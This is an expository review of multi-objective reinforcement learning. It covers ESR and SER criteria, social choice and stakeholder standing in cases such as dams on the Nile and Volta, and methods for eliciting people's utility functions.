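ESR has a long history in decision theory, where it is called expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed which preferences over lotteries it can represent. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) lists four conditions these preferences must meet, including being complete, transitive and continuous. Continuity means that if someone ranks three outcomes, some lottery between the best and the worst is exactly as good to them as the middle one.

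The fourth condition, independence, is the important one here. It requires that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not change which is better. Bowling and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers an apple to a banana and is offered two coins with the same chance of heads. Both coins give chocolate on tails, but on heads the first gives an apple and the second gives a banana. Independence requires this person to prefer the first coin, whatever the chance of heads. A person's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if they rank every lottery by the expected value of some utility function. ESR ranks lotteries this way, with return vectors as the outcomes.

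SER with the product utility breaks independence. A and C are both worth 0, so the resident is indifferent between them. Mixing A half and half with C gives the coin flip, while mixing C with itself just gives C. Independence requires the resident to be indifferent between these two mixtures as well, but under SER the coin flip is worth 25 and C is worth 0.

The only exceptions are utility functions, such as the cube of the summed scores, that rank value vectors in the same order as some linear function. This is because SER treats every lottery as exactly as good as getting its average for certain. For an expected utility function to agree with this, its value at any weighted average of two vectors must equal the same weighted average of its values at those vectors. Only a linear function, with or without an added constant, has this property.

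Whether this counts against SER depends on what the probabilities represent. The 2023 paper *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* describes independence as the irrelevance of unrealised alternatives, meaning that once the coin has landed, the side that did not come up should not affect how good the result is. This is convincing if the town tosses the coin only once, because a resident who ends up with A gets no clean air from the earlier possibility of C.

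But if the town tosses every morning, the days with C do happen. Over a year the residents get very nearly (5, 5), and there is nothing irrational about preferring that to a year of (4, 4). Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions then apply to lotteries between whole years, and the resident can satisfy all of them. So breaking independence is harmless when the average is something that people actually experience. It is a real defect when a planner uses SER for a risk that people take once. (A coin that decides which of two people gets a benefit may have another attraction, fairness, which neither argument covers.)

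### Toxic doses per day, per month and in the long run

Both criteria wait until a run is over before applying utility. One can also apply it at every step and add up the results:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,u(\mathbf{r}_t)\,\Big|\,\pi,\mu_0\right].$$

Mertens and colleagues call this returns of scalarised rewards (RSR). It suits harms that happen all at once, such as car crashes. The risk of injury rises steeply with the force of an impact, and many gentle bumps don't add up to one violent collision.

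The paper's main claim is that a single problem may need all three versions. Toxic substances can do harm through one large dose, a build-up over weeks, or small doses over years. In an invented example, a company has three employees and three tasks, and each task needs one employee a day for 30 days. The employees' skill levels are 0.75, 0.6 and 0.2, and the tasks' toxicity levels are 70, 25 and 10. An employee's daily dose is the toxicity multiplied by one minus the skill level, plus random noise. Without the noise, the doses are as follows.

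| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee 1 | 17.5 | 6.25 | 2.5 |
| Employee 2 | 28 | 10 | 4 |
| Employee 3 | 56 | 20 | 8 |

The dose of each of the three employees is a separate objective. The utility functions give each employee a number close to 1 for doses well below a limit, 0.5 at the limit, and close to 0 for doses far above it, and add the three numbers. The daily limit is 25 and the monthly limit is 400. RSR uses the daily function. ESR applies the monthly function to each month's total, and SER applies it to the average monthly total. A fourth, combined criterion divides the RSR score by 30 and multiplies it by the ESR and SER scores. Each criterion had its own learning algorithm, trained with three random seeds.

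| Criterion | Schedule learned |
|---|---|
| RSR (each day) | Employees mostly stay on the tasks that match their skill |
| ESR (each month) | Employees switch tasks, and all three end up near the monthly limit but sometimes exceed the daily one |
| SER (average month) | Employees 1 and 2 rotate and stay under the limit, while employee 3 goes over it |
| Combined | Employee 3 usually gets the most toxic task, even more often than under SER |

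SER and the combined criterion thus appeared to sacrifice the least skilled employee. Mertens and colleagues conclude that the company needs more staff or better protection, and that an employer who looked only at ESR or RSR might not notice this need.

This is hard to reconcile with the study's own formulas. Without noise, every month is the same, so ESR and SER agree. The utility is then 1.5 if all three employees are exactly at the monthly limit, and about 1.98 if employee 3 always does task 1, employee 1 does task 2 and employee 2 does task 3. ESR therefore favours the sacrifice too, and the gentler schedule probably results from the algorithm that learned it.

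The combined result has a similar problem. If every employee stays on the task with their own number, the combined score is about 10.9, against 7.9 for the schedule that sacrifices employee 3. The search apparently missed a better schedule, so its result doesn't show which schedule is best under the criterion. The higher-scoring schedule isn't safe either, because employee 1 would take in 525 units a month. Employee 3's health can be traded away because the utility function adds up the employees' numbers, and changing the timescale doesn't change that.

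The experiment used only three seeds and one invented company, so it can't show how often the criteria disagree in practice. It also used a different algorithm for each criterion, so it can't show why the schedules differed. The case for several timescales therefore rests on the examples. In radiotherapy, doctors have to limit the damage from each session and also deliver a large enough total dose to kill the tumour. A delivery company may care about its average costs, but a few very late orders can also ruin its reputation. Kim and colleagues had combined two of the levels earlier in 2026. Their method applies several utility functions to each run, averages each of them, and then applies another function to the averages. It doesn't separately account for harms that occur within a single day.

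### Sets of policies for single runs

A planner who doesn't know the utility function needs a different set of candidates under ESR, because the Pareto front can leave out the best policy. The coin flip removes B from the front although B is the better choice for a single day. Röpke, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making*, give almost the same example with a patient and two treatments. They propose comparing whole distributions of return vectors instead of their averages.

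One policy distributionally dominates another if two conditions hold. First, for every vector $\mathbf{v}$, it must be no more likely to end at or below $\mathbf{v}$ on all objectives:

$$\Pr(\boldsymbol{\rho}^{\pi}\le\mathbf{v})\ \le\ \Pr(\boldsymbol{\rho}^{\pi'}\le\mathbf{v})\quad\text{for every }\mathbf{v}.$$

Second, for at least one objective taken alone, the dominating policy must be less likely than the other policy to end at or below some level. The policies that no other policy dominates in this sense form the distributional undominated set, which always contains the Pareto front.

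In the town, B always ends at or below (4, 4) and the coin flip never does, which favours the coin flip. But the coin flip ends at or below (10, 0) half the time, and B never does. Neither dominates the other, so B stays in the set.

Röpke and colleagues prove that the set is sufficient for people who are "multivariate risk-averse". For two objectives and a smooth utility function, this means that an extra point on one objective is worth no more when the other score is high than when it is low ($\partial^2 u/\partial x\,\partial y\le 0$). The product utility doesn't meet this condition, because an extra point of speed is worth more when the air is clean. The proof therefore doesn't cover the function they use in their own patient example.

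Suppose one policy gives (11, 1) or (1, 10) with equal probability, and another gives (10, 10) or (1, 1) with equal probability. The first distributionally dominates the second, so the set leaves the second out. But if utility is the product of the two values, the expected utility is 10.5 for the first policy and 50.5 for the second.

The sets are also large. On randomly generated problems with 15 states, four actions and seven steps, the distributional undominated set had 639 policies on average, and only about 3 per cent of them were on the Pareto front. Finding the set took 17 hours on average, even though the algorithm capped the number of candidates it kept during the search. A smaller version, which also leaves out policies that a mixture of others dominates, still had about half as many policies as the full set. Nobody choosing a treatment could look through 300 options, so the planner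 would first have to learn more about the patient's preferences.

### Which preferences each criterion can express

*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying a goal by which rankings of policies each can produce. It shows that SER can produce every ranking that ESR can, and some that ESR can't. For example, a council may want at least a 50 per cent chance of a perfectly clean day and not care about any further increase. SER can express this by applying a threshold to the average. Under ESR, if a clean day has higher utility than other days, a higher chance of one is always better.

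SER can do more, even though it uses only averages, because Subramani and colleagues let the designer choose the objectives freely. The designer can add one objective for each combination of a state, an action and a next state, which counts how often that combination occurs. The averages of these counts together identify the policy's whole distribution of runs. But a problem with 100 states and 10 actions would need 100,000 objectives, and Subramani and colleagues say this may be infeasible. With only the town's two objectives, SER gives the daily coin flip the same score as a policy that gives (5, 5) every day, whereas ESR with the product utility gives them different scores.

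The result also assumes stationary policies, which ignore the past. In the Monday and Tuesday problem, suppose Tuesday's state contains no record of Monday. The policy of picking the opposite of Monday's reward and the policy of tossing a coin then lead to the same states and actions equally often on average. Any objective that depends only on the current step has the same average under both, so SER must rank them equally however many such objectives the designer adds. ESR gives them utilities of 16 and 8 respectively. SER can distinguish them only if the designer puts Monday's reward into the state, as the ESR algorithms do.

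## Whose preferences the utility function represents

SER and ESR differ in when they apply the utility function. When several people have to live with the result, someone must also decide whose utility function it is. The friends who leave their holiday to software agents are a simple example. Suppose the agents have found three options:

| Holiday | Cost per person | Walk to the beach | Sun per day | Museums within 20 km |
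|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resort | €900 | 2 minutes | 10 hours | 3 |
| City | €700 | 45 minutes | 8 hours | 40 |
| Village | €400 | 20 minutes | 9 hours | 5 |

All the friends will get the same holiday, so this is a team reward. Nobody disputes the figures, but Ana wants to swim every day, Ben wants museums and Carla is short of money, so each has a different first choice.

Even with the same table, what counts as a good choice depends on whom the designer is working for. If each agent serves only its own friend, there are three utility functions and no holiday that is best overall. A travel agent who wants the three to stay friends would look for an outcome that is fair to all of them. If a company has sent them to find a place for its summer party, only the company's preferences matter, and Ana's wish to swim doesn't count.

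### Five settings

Rădulescu and colleagues turn these distinctions into a taxonomy. Rewards can be shared by the team or differ between individuals, and there are three kinds of utility. With team utility, all the agents serve one interest, while with individual utility each agent serves its own. With social choice utility, the designer takes the point of view of the whole group and combines the individual utilities with a social welfare function. Rădulescu and colleagues rule out one of the six resulting combinations.

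| | Team utility | Individual utility | Social choice utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team reward | A coverage set | A stable joint policy, or a coverage set to negotiate over | The joint policy with the highest social welfare, with payments that encourage honesty |
| Individual rewards | Excluded | A stable joint policy, or each agent's best responses to the others | The joint policy with the highest social welfare, with payments that encourage honesty |

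Sharing a utility function does not make the excluded combination possible, because two people with the same function can still prefer different outcomes. Suppose both commuters give euros and minutes a weight of 0.5 each. If X takes the taxi and Y takes the train, X's utility is −15 and Y's is −17.5. If they swap, X's utility is −17.5 and Y's is −15. X prefers the first arrangement and Y the second, so Rădulescu and colleagues count this as individual utility.

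An employer who pays for both trips might still want a single score for them. The employer could add the two payoff vectors, which would make them a team reward, or combine the two utilities, which is social choice. Engineers sometimes train cooperating agents on slightly different rewards so that each can tell what its own actions contributed. Rădulescu and colleagues still classify this as a team reward with a team utility, because the agents work towards the same goal for the system.

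With a team reward and a team utility, the solution is a coverage set, as it is for a single decision-maker. This is by far the most common setting in the literature, perhaps because it is relatively simple.

When agents share a team reward but have individual utilities, agent $i$ wants to maximise its own $u_i(\mathbf{V}^{\pi})$ but controls only part of $\pi$. The holiday is an example if each agent serves one friend. Another is an online game in which a team goes on quests together and every player receives the same experience points, currency and gear. A player who needs gear and one who needs currency prefer different quests. The agents can look for a joint policy that none of them has a reason to abandon, or they can compute a coverage set and negotiate over it. Negotiation works only if they all agree, preferably by contract, to carry out the policy they choose.

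A coverage set can leave out a good compromise, though. Suppose one resident of the town gives speed a weight of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1. A is worth 9 to the first and 1 to the second, C is worth 1 and 9, and B is worth 4 to both. The convex coverage set has a favourite for each of them, but it leaves out B, so the residents will never discuss that compromise unless somebody adds it to the list. (If the town allows random mixing, tossing a coin between A and C is worth 5 to each of them on average.)

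Each commuter has their own rewards and utility function. Here a coverage set can describe one agent's possible best responses to the others, but the agent needs a separate set for every combination of behaviours the others might adopt. This quickly becomes infeasible unless the agent can narrow the others' behaviour down to a few possibilities.

Under social choice, the designer maximises a welfare function $W$ that can depend on the value vectors as well as on the utilities:

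$$\max_{\pi}\ W\big(u_1(\mathbf{V}_1^{\pi}),\dots,u_n(\mathbf{V}_n^{\pi}),\,\mathbf{V}_1^{\pi},\dots,\mathbf{V}_n^{\pi}\big).$$

With a team reward, all the $\mathbf{V}_i^{\pi}$ are the same. Rădulescu and colleagues give the example of traffic, where welfare might depend on pollution and on how fairly traffic lights divide waiting time between vehicles. Putting pollution directly into $W$ lets a city count it even if no driver cares about it, which helps residents who have no agent. For individual rewards, they give the example of an auction, where welfare may depend on the quality of the winning bid and on whether the payments are fair. In both cases the designer also has to discourage people from lying about their preferences, usually through a system of payments.

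The taxonomy classifies problems by whether the rewards are shared, which is mostly a fact about the environment, and by the kind of utility, which is a choice about whom to serve. Designers usually make that choice before they ask anyone for their preferences.

### Choosing the objectives

Some preferences are lost even earlier, when the designers decide what to measure. If a system doesn't measure noise, a resident kept awake by lorries can answer every question about speed and air quality and still have no influence on noise. Leaving out an objective has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero in everyone's utility function.

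A model of the Nile shows how this can favour some groups over others. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Water Management*, Osika, Rădulescu and colleagues (2025) describe the river as a vital resource for ten countries. Their model covers four dams and has four objectives, which belong to only three of the countries. Two are Egypt's (its irrigation deficit and the water level behind the High Aswan Dam), one is Sudan's (its irrigation deficit) and one is Ethiopia's (power from its new dam). If a planner gave all four objectives the same weight on some common scale, Egypt's interests would get half of the weight, and Sudan's and Ethiopia's a quarter each. Osika and colleagues mention that Sudan might also benefit if Ethiopia's dam reduced flooding, but flooding isn't one of the objectives.

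The team built the model to compare algorithms, and none of this is a fault in a benchmark. A specialised method from water management found an average of 327 undominated policies, far more than the reinforcement learning methods found. But if negotiators used the model, even 327 policies would offer them only different trade-offs between the same four measures.

A single objective can also combine the interests of two groups. People on the lake's shore have different reasons for wanting the water kept within its range, and Hayes and colleagues mention both floods and recreation. A homeowner may worry only about the water rising above the range, and a boat owner only about it falling below. If the system records only how often the level is within the range, no weight on that objective can favour one of them over the other. Rădulescu accordingly includes the ability to spot missing or overlooked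 dimensions among the features that tools for learning preferences will need.

### The dams on the Lower Volta

*Quantifying the trade-offs in re-operating dams for the environment* (Owusu, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues, 2023) shows how much these choices can matter, using a simulation of two dams in Ghana. The larger, the Akosombo Dam, opened in 1965 and once supplied over 70 per cent of the country's electricity. Before then, the river's flow fell to about 36 cubic metres a second in March and rose to about 5,100 in September and October. The dam evened this out to about 1,000 all year. Creek fishing, floodplain farming and clam fishing, which had provided three-quarters of the income of people along the river in 1954, collapsed.

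The researchers simulated 29 years of daily releases and searched for undominated policies with four objectives: hydropower, irrigation, flood control and an environmental flow. An environmental flow is a pattern of releases that would restore some of what the river used to provide. They repeated the search with three such patterns. The first keeps the river low from November to March so that clam larvae can survive. The other two have high water in September and October, which supports fishing and farming on flooded land, and low water for the rest of the year. The third has the highest flood and a stricter limit in the dry months.

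Akosombo must produce 4,415 gigawatt-hours (GWh) each year, which is its firm energy requirement. The table shows how much each flow conflicts with this requirement.

| Environmental flow | Time the flow is met if Akosombo produces 4,415 GWh | Akosombo's output if the flow is met 80 per cent of the time | Cut in firm energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low water for clams | about 60% | 3,903 GWh | about 12% |
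| Flood of at least 2,300 m³/s | about 49% | 3,000 GWh | about 32% |
| Flood of at least 3,000 m³/s | about 47% | 2,711 GWh | about 38% |

Owusu and colleagues didn't ask anyone for weights. They picked out the policy that did best on each objective, as if each group cared about nothing else. They also looked for policies that were "fair" to hydropower, generating at least 4,415 GWh, or to the environment, meeting the flow at least 80 per cent of the time. Under the present climate no policy was fair to both, whichever flow they used. The results also show that "the environment" covers several interests, which require giving up different amounts of power. Meeting the third flow reduces power generation by more than three times as much as meeting the clams' flow, so a government that gave the environment a weight would still have to say whose use of the river it meant.

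The way the study scores the flows also hides the interests of farmers who need flooded fields. The score is the share of days on which the river is within the recommended range, and the two flood months make up only a sixth of the year. A policy can therefore score 83 per cent without releasing any floods, and even the best environmental policies for the second and third flows scored no higher. These policies do very little for those farmers. Other people would lose from a flood because they now live permanently on the old floodplain, and water released above the turbines' capacity generates no power.

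The objectives leave out some interests. Changes in the river's sediment contribute to erosion on the coasts of Togo and Benin. Greenhouse gas emissions would rise if Ghana replaced the lost hydropower with power from fossil fuels, which already supply most of its electricity.

Scaling can also change which policy a planner chooses. Planners often rescale each objective to run from 0 for the worst result to 1 for the best. Owusu and colleagues do this for their graphs, where the scale for Akosombo runs from 845 to 5,100 GWh. Suppose a planner used that scale to make the decision, scored the clams' flow by the percentage of time it occurs, from 0 to 100, and gave power and clams equal weight. Going from 60 to 80 per cent is a gain of 0.20 for the clams. It reduces generation by 512 GWh, which is 0.12 on the power scale, so the planner would choose the higher flow. But if the planner had considered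 only policies that produce between 2,711 and 4,415 GWh, the same 512 GWh would be 0.30 on the scale, and the planner would choose more power. The choice changes because the range of policies considered is narrower, even though the weights and the two options are the same.

### Standing, measurement and aggregation

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, sets out three questions for anyone designing a system to follow the views of a group: whose views count (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). In the taxonomy's terms, the answers determine which functions $u_i$ exist, how the designers estimate them, and what $W$ is.

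Self-driving cars illustrate standing. Driving faster saves the passengers time, while driving efficiently saves energy and pollutes less. If a car learns how to drive from its passengers, only they have standing. The difference is not trivial, since a study that Baum cites found that fuel efficiency varied by 13 per cent depending on how the car was programmed.

About a quarter of the world's people are under 15 and cannot vote. Baum thinks this may matter little if their parents have standing, because parents care about their children's future. People who are not yet born have no such protection, and neither do livestock on a farm run by robots that learn only from humans. They would need a proxy, and the designers would have to choose the proxy and find out the proxy's views.

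The way preferences are measured can change the result even for one person. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. Her car will learn to go fast if it watches her drive, but to save energy if it gives her a questionnaire. By contrast, the way preferences are combined matters only where people disagree. If all three friends wanted the village, any sensible method would choose it.

Baum argues that designers can't avoid these questions by letting the system work out the answers from what people want, because the system needs an initial group of people to consult. In the United States and elsewhere, for example, women first got the vote because men voted to give it to them. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum (a different Baum) and Slavkovik (2025) agree, and add that combining people's views moves the moral choices to another part of the design, where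 they are often harder to see. The group can also change afterwards. Baum warns in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* that people could bias the result by altering society, for instance through fertility policy.

This argument shows that designers can't be neutral, but some of their options may still be less arbitrary than others. Baum accepts that consulting people can reduce how far designers impose their own views. Letting each agent pursue its own utility removes the need for a welfare function, but it doesn't avoid the problem, because people without an agent get no say in the outcome.

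Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) faced all three questions in *WeBuildAI*, a project with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit whose volunteers take surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations that distribute it. Staff often chose recipients for convenience, and 20 per cent of the organisations received 70 per cent of the donations. The researchers helped donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff build models of their own views, which weighed factors such as distance and local poverty. For each donation, an algorithm counted the models' outputs as votes to choose the recipient. On past data, it distributed donations more fairly than staff had, without making deliveries less efficient.

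The people who eat the food had no models of their own. The non-profit had no contact details for them, for privacy reasons, and earlier interviews suggested that they generally knew nothing about how the food reached them, so staff at the recipient organisations represented them. This was reasonable for a first trial, but the clients' preferences counted only as far as the staff knew and shared them. Lee and colleagues planned to look for ways to include clients later. The researchers also chose the factors, keeping those that people had mentioned most often and for which reliable data existed. A concern without reliable data therefore had no weight, even if the person who raised it had a vote.

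### One utility function for a whole team

A single team utility can hide disagreement. Rădulescu and colleagues suggest that when people have linear utilities, one could average their weights to find a default compromise, which they can then try to improve by negotiating. Suppose the town does this for two residents. The average weight on speed is 0.5 if both residents give it 0.5, but also if one gives it 0.9 and the other 0.1. The team utility is therefore the same in both cases, with A and C tied on 5 points. But A is worth 5 to each resident in the first case, and 9 to one and 1 to the other in the second. An official who sees only the team utility can't tell which case applies.

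In *From Friction to Synergy*, Rădulescu criticises traditional reinforcement learning for collapsing complex trade-offs into a single reward. A team utility can create a similar problem even if it keeps the objectives separate, by merging people's preferences before anyone has looked at how they differ.

The usual reply is that some groups have only one mandate. Rådulescu's group gives a company and a football team as examples. A delivery company is entitled to decide how much fuel an hour's delay is worth and to have all its vans follow that decision, which the team utility records. A driver who would rather save fuel can argue for it inside the company, but the vans would work badly together if each followed its own driver's priorities.

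This is convincing for the agents that work for the organisation, but not for everyone their actions affect. The Volta River Authority runs both dams in Ghana and can reasonably use one utility function to coordinate them, but that doesn't entitle it to speak for the people downstream. In a 2016 survey of more than 400 people over 50 in the area, cited by Owusu and colleagues, about 92 per cent said they had been better off under the river's natural flow. Their memories of life more than 50 years earlier may be unreliable, and the survey left out younger residents and Ghanaians elsewhere who benefit from the electricity. But a utility function based only on the authority's interest in electricity would not include these views at all.

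An organisation with one mandate may not have a single utility function ready to use. The staff of 412 Food Rescue all work to reduce waste and feed people who lack food, but that mission doesn't determine how many extra miles a volunteer should drive to reach a poorer neighbourhood. Building the models exposed inconsistencies in how the organisation's managers made decisions.

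## Finding out what a stakeholder's utility function is

People can rarely write down their own utility function, even if they answer every question honestly. Preference elicitation means learning the function by asking questions or observing choices. The simplest method is direct weighting, in which people say how important each objective is, for example 70 per cent for cost and 30 per cent for travel time. This is quick, but the numbers mean little unless the person has units in mind. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) raises a related objection to a method that shows people two options and a set of weights, then asks which option is better under those weights. The objection is that people can't answer unless they can already put numbers on their utilities.

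### Trade-off questions

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), the classic text of multi-attribute utility theory, derives weights from questions about concrete trade-offs. Take a commuter whose train costs 5 euros and takes 30 minutes. The planner asks what fare would make a 10-minute taxi ride exactly as good as the train, and the commuter says 15 euros. If utility is linear, with weights $w_c$ on euros and $w_t$ on minutes, then

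$$15w_c + 10w_t = 5w_c + 30w_t \quad\Rightarrow\quad w_c = 2w_t.$$

The weights add up to 1, so they are 2/3 for euros and 1/3 for minutes, and a minute is worth 50 cents. This commuter should choose the train over a 20-euro taxi, but should choose a shared taxi for 10 euros over the train. With $d$ objectives, the planner needs $d-1$ such answers.

Another question can test whether utility is linear. At 50 cents a minute, a 20-minute bus ride for 10 euros should be as good as the train. If the commuter would pay only 7 euros for it, the first ten minutes saved are worth 2 euros and the next ten are worth 8, so no single weight on time is right. Keeney and Raiffa's theory allows for this by giving each objective its own curve and adding the results. This works if the trade-off between any two objectives doesn't depend on the levels of the others.

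Under ESR the planner also has to ask about gambles. A commuter might consider a guaranteed journey time of 22 minutes just as good as a coin flip between 10 and 30 minutes. If 10 minutes has a utility of 1 and 30 minutes has a utility of 0, then 22 minutes has a utility of 0.5. Under SER the planner can ask about averages instead.

### Comparing, ranking and clustering

Finding the exact point of indifference is hard. In *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018) point out that numerical ratings are unnatural for people and can vary with their mood. People find it easier to say that one film is better than another, and these answers tend to be more stable.

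Each comparison rules out some utility functions. Suppose a resident of the town has a linear utility with weight $w$ on speed. If the resident prefers A, which scores (10, 0), to B, which scores (4, 4), then $10w > 4$, so $w$ must be above 0.4 and two-fifths of the possible weights are eliminated.

In the usual pairwise method, the winner of each comparison is compared with a new policy next. If a resident sees five policies and the first wins every time, the comparisons show which is the favourite but not the order of the other four. Zintgraf and colleagues tried queries that collect more information. In a ranking query, the person inserts each new policy into an ordered list. In a clustering query, they pick a favourite and sort the rest into groups, such as good and bad. With two policies in each group, this gives six comparisons, because the favourite beats both good policies and each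 good policy beats both bad ones. In a fourth type of query, the person ranks only the top few.

### Elicitation with Gaussian processes

Zintgraf and colleagues use the answers to update a probability distribution over utility functions. Suppose, for example, that the planner thinks a resident's utility is equally likely to be the average of the two scores, their product, or the speed score if air quality is at least 4 and zero otherwise. The average is higher for A, by 5 to 4, while the other two functions are higher for B. The planner asks which policy the resident prefers, and the resident chooses B. If people answer such questions correctly 90 per cent of the time, the probability that the resident's utility is the average falls from 33 to about 5 per cent, and the probability of each of the other two functions rises to about 47 per cent.

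A Gaussian process does the same for infinitely many functions. It gives a best guess of every value vector's utility and a measure of how uncertain that guess is. It also specifies how closely the utilities of different vectors are related. If the resident turns out to like (4, 4), the estimate for (4.1, 3.9) rises too, while the estimate for (10, 0) barely changes.

Before the first question, the program has only this prior distribution. It then asks the person to compare two policies. Since people make mistakes, the program assumes that they judge each policy's utility with a random error of standard deviation $\sigma$. The probability that they choose $\mathbf{v}_1$ over $\mathbf{v}_2$ is then

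$$\Pr(\mathbf{v}_1 \succ \mathbf{v}_2 \mid u) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{u(\mathbf{v}_1)-u(\mathbf{v}_2)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.1$, someone picks the better policy about 76 per cent of the time if the utilities differ by 0.1, and 98 per cent of the time if they differ by 0.3. Bayes' rule combines this probability with the prior to give an updated distribution.

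To choose the next question, the program calculates each policy's expected improvement, which is how far its utility would exceed the current favourite's on average, counting any shortfall as zero. A policy can score well because its estimated utility is high or because the estimate is very uncertain. The person compares the highest-scoring policy with those already seen, the program updates its estimates again, and the process repeats until the person is satisfied.

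A Gaussian process doesn't assume that more of each objective is better, so Zintgraf and colleagues add this information in two ways. They start by guessing that utility is a linear function with equal weights on all objectives. They also add virtual comparisons, which the person never sees. In these, every policy shown to the person is preferred to an imaginary one with the worst score on every objective, and an imaginary one with the best score on every objective is preferred to every policy shown. Both additions helped in simulations, but keeping the linear guess throughout eventually gave worse results than never using it, so they recommend dropping it after the first few questions.

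### Simulated users, job offers and Amsterdam's traffic

The main simulations had five objectives and 100 runs for each setting. Ranking, clustering and top-ranking all led to better policies than pairwise comparison, especially when the answers were noisy. Each simulated user's utility was always a sum of separate contributions from the objectives, so the value of cleaner air never depended on how well traffic moved. The simulations therefore don't show how well the method works for a utility such as the product of the air and traffic scores.

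Zintgraf and colleagues then recruited 50 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The participants chose between job offers that differed in salary, days of working from home and length of probation. They had one minute with each query type, and answered about 15 pairwise queries or 8 to 10 ranking or clustering queries in that time. They most often named ranking as their favourite and liked clustering least. But all three types led to similar utility after the same number of queries, so the advantage seen in the simulations did not reappear. The participants were acting on a written description of somebody else's preferences, which let the researchers score the results. But this meant they did not have to work out what they wanted themselves, which is the hardest part of elicitation.

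Two traffic experts from the city of Amsterdam used their own judgement to look for the best of 75 undominated traffic-control settings, scored on 11 objectives such as delays and queue lengths for different road users. They needed 22 and 20 queries with pairwise comparison but 8 and 12 with ranking, which both preferred. They chose the same setting as each other when ranking, but different settings when comparing pairs. This agreement is encouraging for ranking, but with two people it could be a coincidence, and nobody knows which setting was best for either of them.

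### Asking while the agent is still learning

The Amsterdam experts chose from finished policies. An agent can also ask a stakeholder questions while it is still learning what its actions do, so that it doesn't waste effort on options the stakeholder would never choose. GUTS, which Roijers, Zintgraf and colleagues (2021) describe in *Interactive Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits with Gaussian Process Utility Models*, is a method of this kind for bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses from a fixed set of actions and learns the average reward vector of each.

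Before every action, GUTS samples a plausible set of average rewards based on what it has learned so far and removes the dominated actions. It then samples two plausible utility functions. If the best action differs between them, and the rewards observed for those two actions differ by a statistically significant amount, GUTS asks the person which of the two average rewards they prefer. It therefore asks questions less often as it learns.

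One test resembled the town. The best action gave (0.4, 0.4) and the person's utility was proportional to the product of the two values, so no weighted sum would have selected it. GUTS learned to choose this action, while an earlier method that assumed linear utility kept losing utility. In a harder test with 20 actions and two objectives, the researchers compared GUTS with an agent that knew the utility function from the start. They measured regret, the total utility lost by not always taking the best action. After 1,500 actions, GUTS had only 5.8 per cent more regret than that agent.

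That figure applies when the simulated person can answer a question before every action. The researchers also made the agent wait between questions, with the following results after 500 actions.

| Minimum wait (actions) | Extra regret compared with knowing the utility function | Questions asked, compared with no wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18.6% | 78.9% |
| 10 | 25.3% | 64.1% |
| 20 | 38.8% | 45.4% |

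The timing of questions matters too. *Interactively Learning the User's Utility for Best-Arm Identification* (Reymond, Bargiacchi and colleagues, 2024) tested an agent with a fixed number of trials and questions on simulated people with linear utilities. The agent found the best action in 67.8 per cent of cases when it asked all its questions at the end, 72.7 per cent when it asked them at the start, and 75.1 per cent when it spread them out. Questions at the end come too late to stop the agent from spending trials on unwanted actions, while at the start the agent doesn't yet know which trade-offs are realistic. An agent that knew the utility function succeeded in 83.3 per cent of cases. Planning when to ask closed part of the gap between that result and spreading questions out, but took a lot of computation.

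All of these results come from simulated people and a single agent. In 2019, Rădulescu and colleagues knew of no work in which several agents negotiated while still learning.

### Noisy answers and wrong assumptions

In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked members of academic communities to compare possible results of the US system for allocating donor hearts. Each result consisted of six measures, including the years of life gained per donor, the survival rate on the waiting list and the distance the hearts travel. Their program assumed that utility was a weighted sum of these measures and used each answer to narrow down the weights. The 26 people who finished needed about 40 questions on average.

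The researchers then asked each person to compare ten more random pairs of options. The learned utility function predicted 75.8 per cent of the answers, or 80 per cent without the 12 cases that people called too close to call. Most of the errors concerned options that were nearly equal, so choosing the wrong one would make little difference to the person. Without the close calls, accuracy rises to 93.6 per cent if we also ignore disagreements where the predicted utilities differ by at most 0.1.

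The usual way to handle noisy answers is to use a model that allows for some wrong ones, because a method that treats every answer as certain may permanently rule out the right function after one mistake. Zilberstein and colleagues chose their algorithm partly because, in noisy simulations, its error was 30 per cent lower than that of an alternative that needed about as many questions. GUTS worked well when the noise was about 2 or 10 per cent of the highest utility, but became unstable at 20 per cent.

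Answers can also seem inconsistent because the program assumes the wrong form of utility function. Suppose a resident prefers B to both A and C. With linear utility, preferring B to A requires a speed weight below 0.4, and preferring B to C requires one above 0.6. A program that assumes linearity will treat one of these answers as a mistake, although both make sense for someone who wants a compromise. Asking more questions won't help, because no weight fits both answers.

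Zilberstein and colleagues tested their assumption that utility is linear by giving language models the answers and written explanations of 13 participants. The best model predicted 79.2 per cent of the test answers, compared with 82.3 per cent for linear utility. Each participant answered ten test questions, so the difference is only four answers out of 130. This is some evidence that linear utility was good enough here, but fitting a non-linear function to the same answers would be a more direct test.

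### When the question shapes the answer

A harder objection is that people may have no settled preference before someone asks, so that their answer depends on how the planner puts the question. Earlier surveys about organ allocation often asked which of two patients should come first. Zilberstein and colleagues argue that this confuses means with ends, and that people should judge the long-run results of the whole system instead. This is a good reply if people care only about results, but someone may also care about how the system treats each patient, such as whether it passes over someone because of their age, and aggregate results don't show that.

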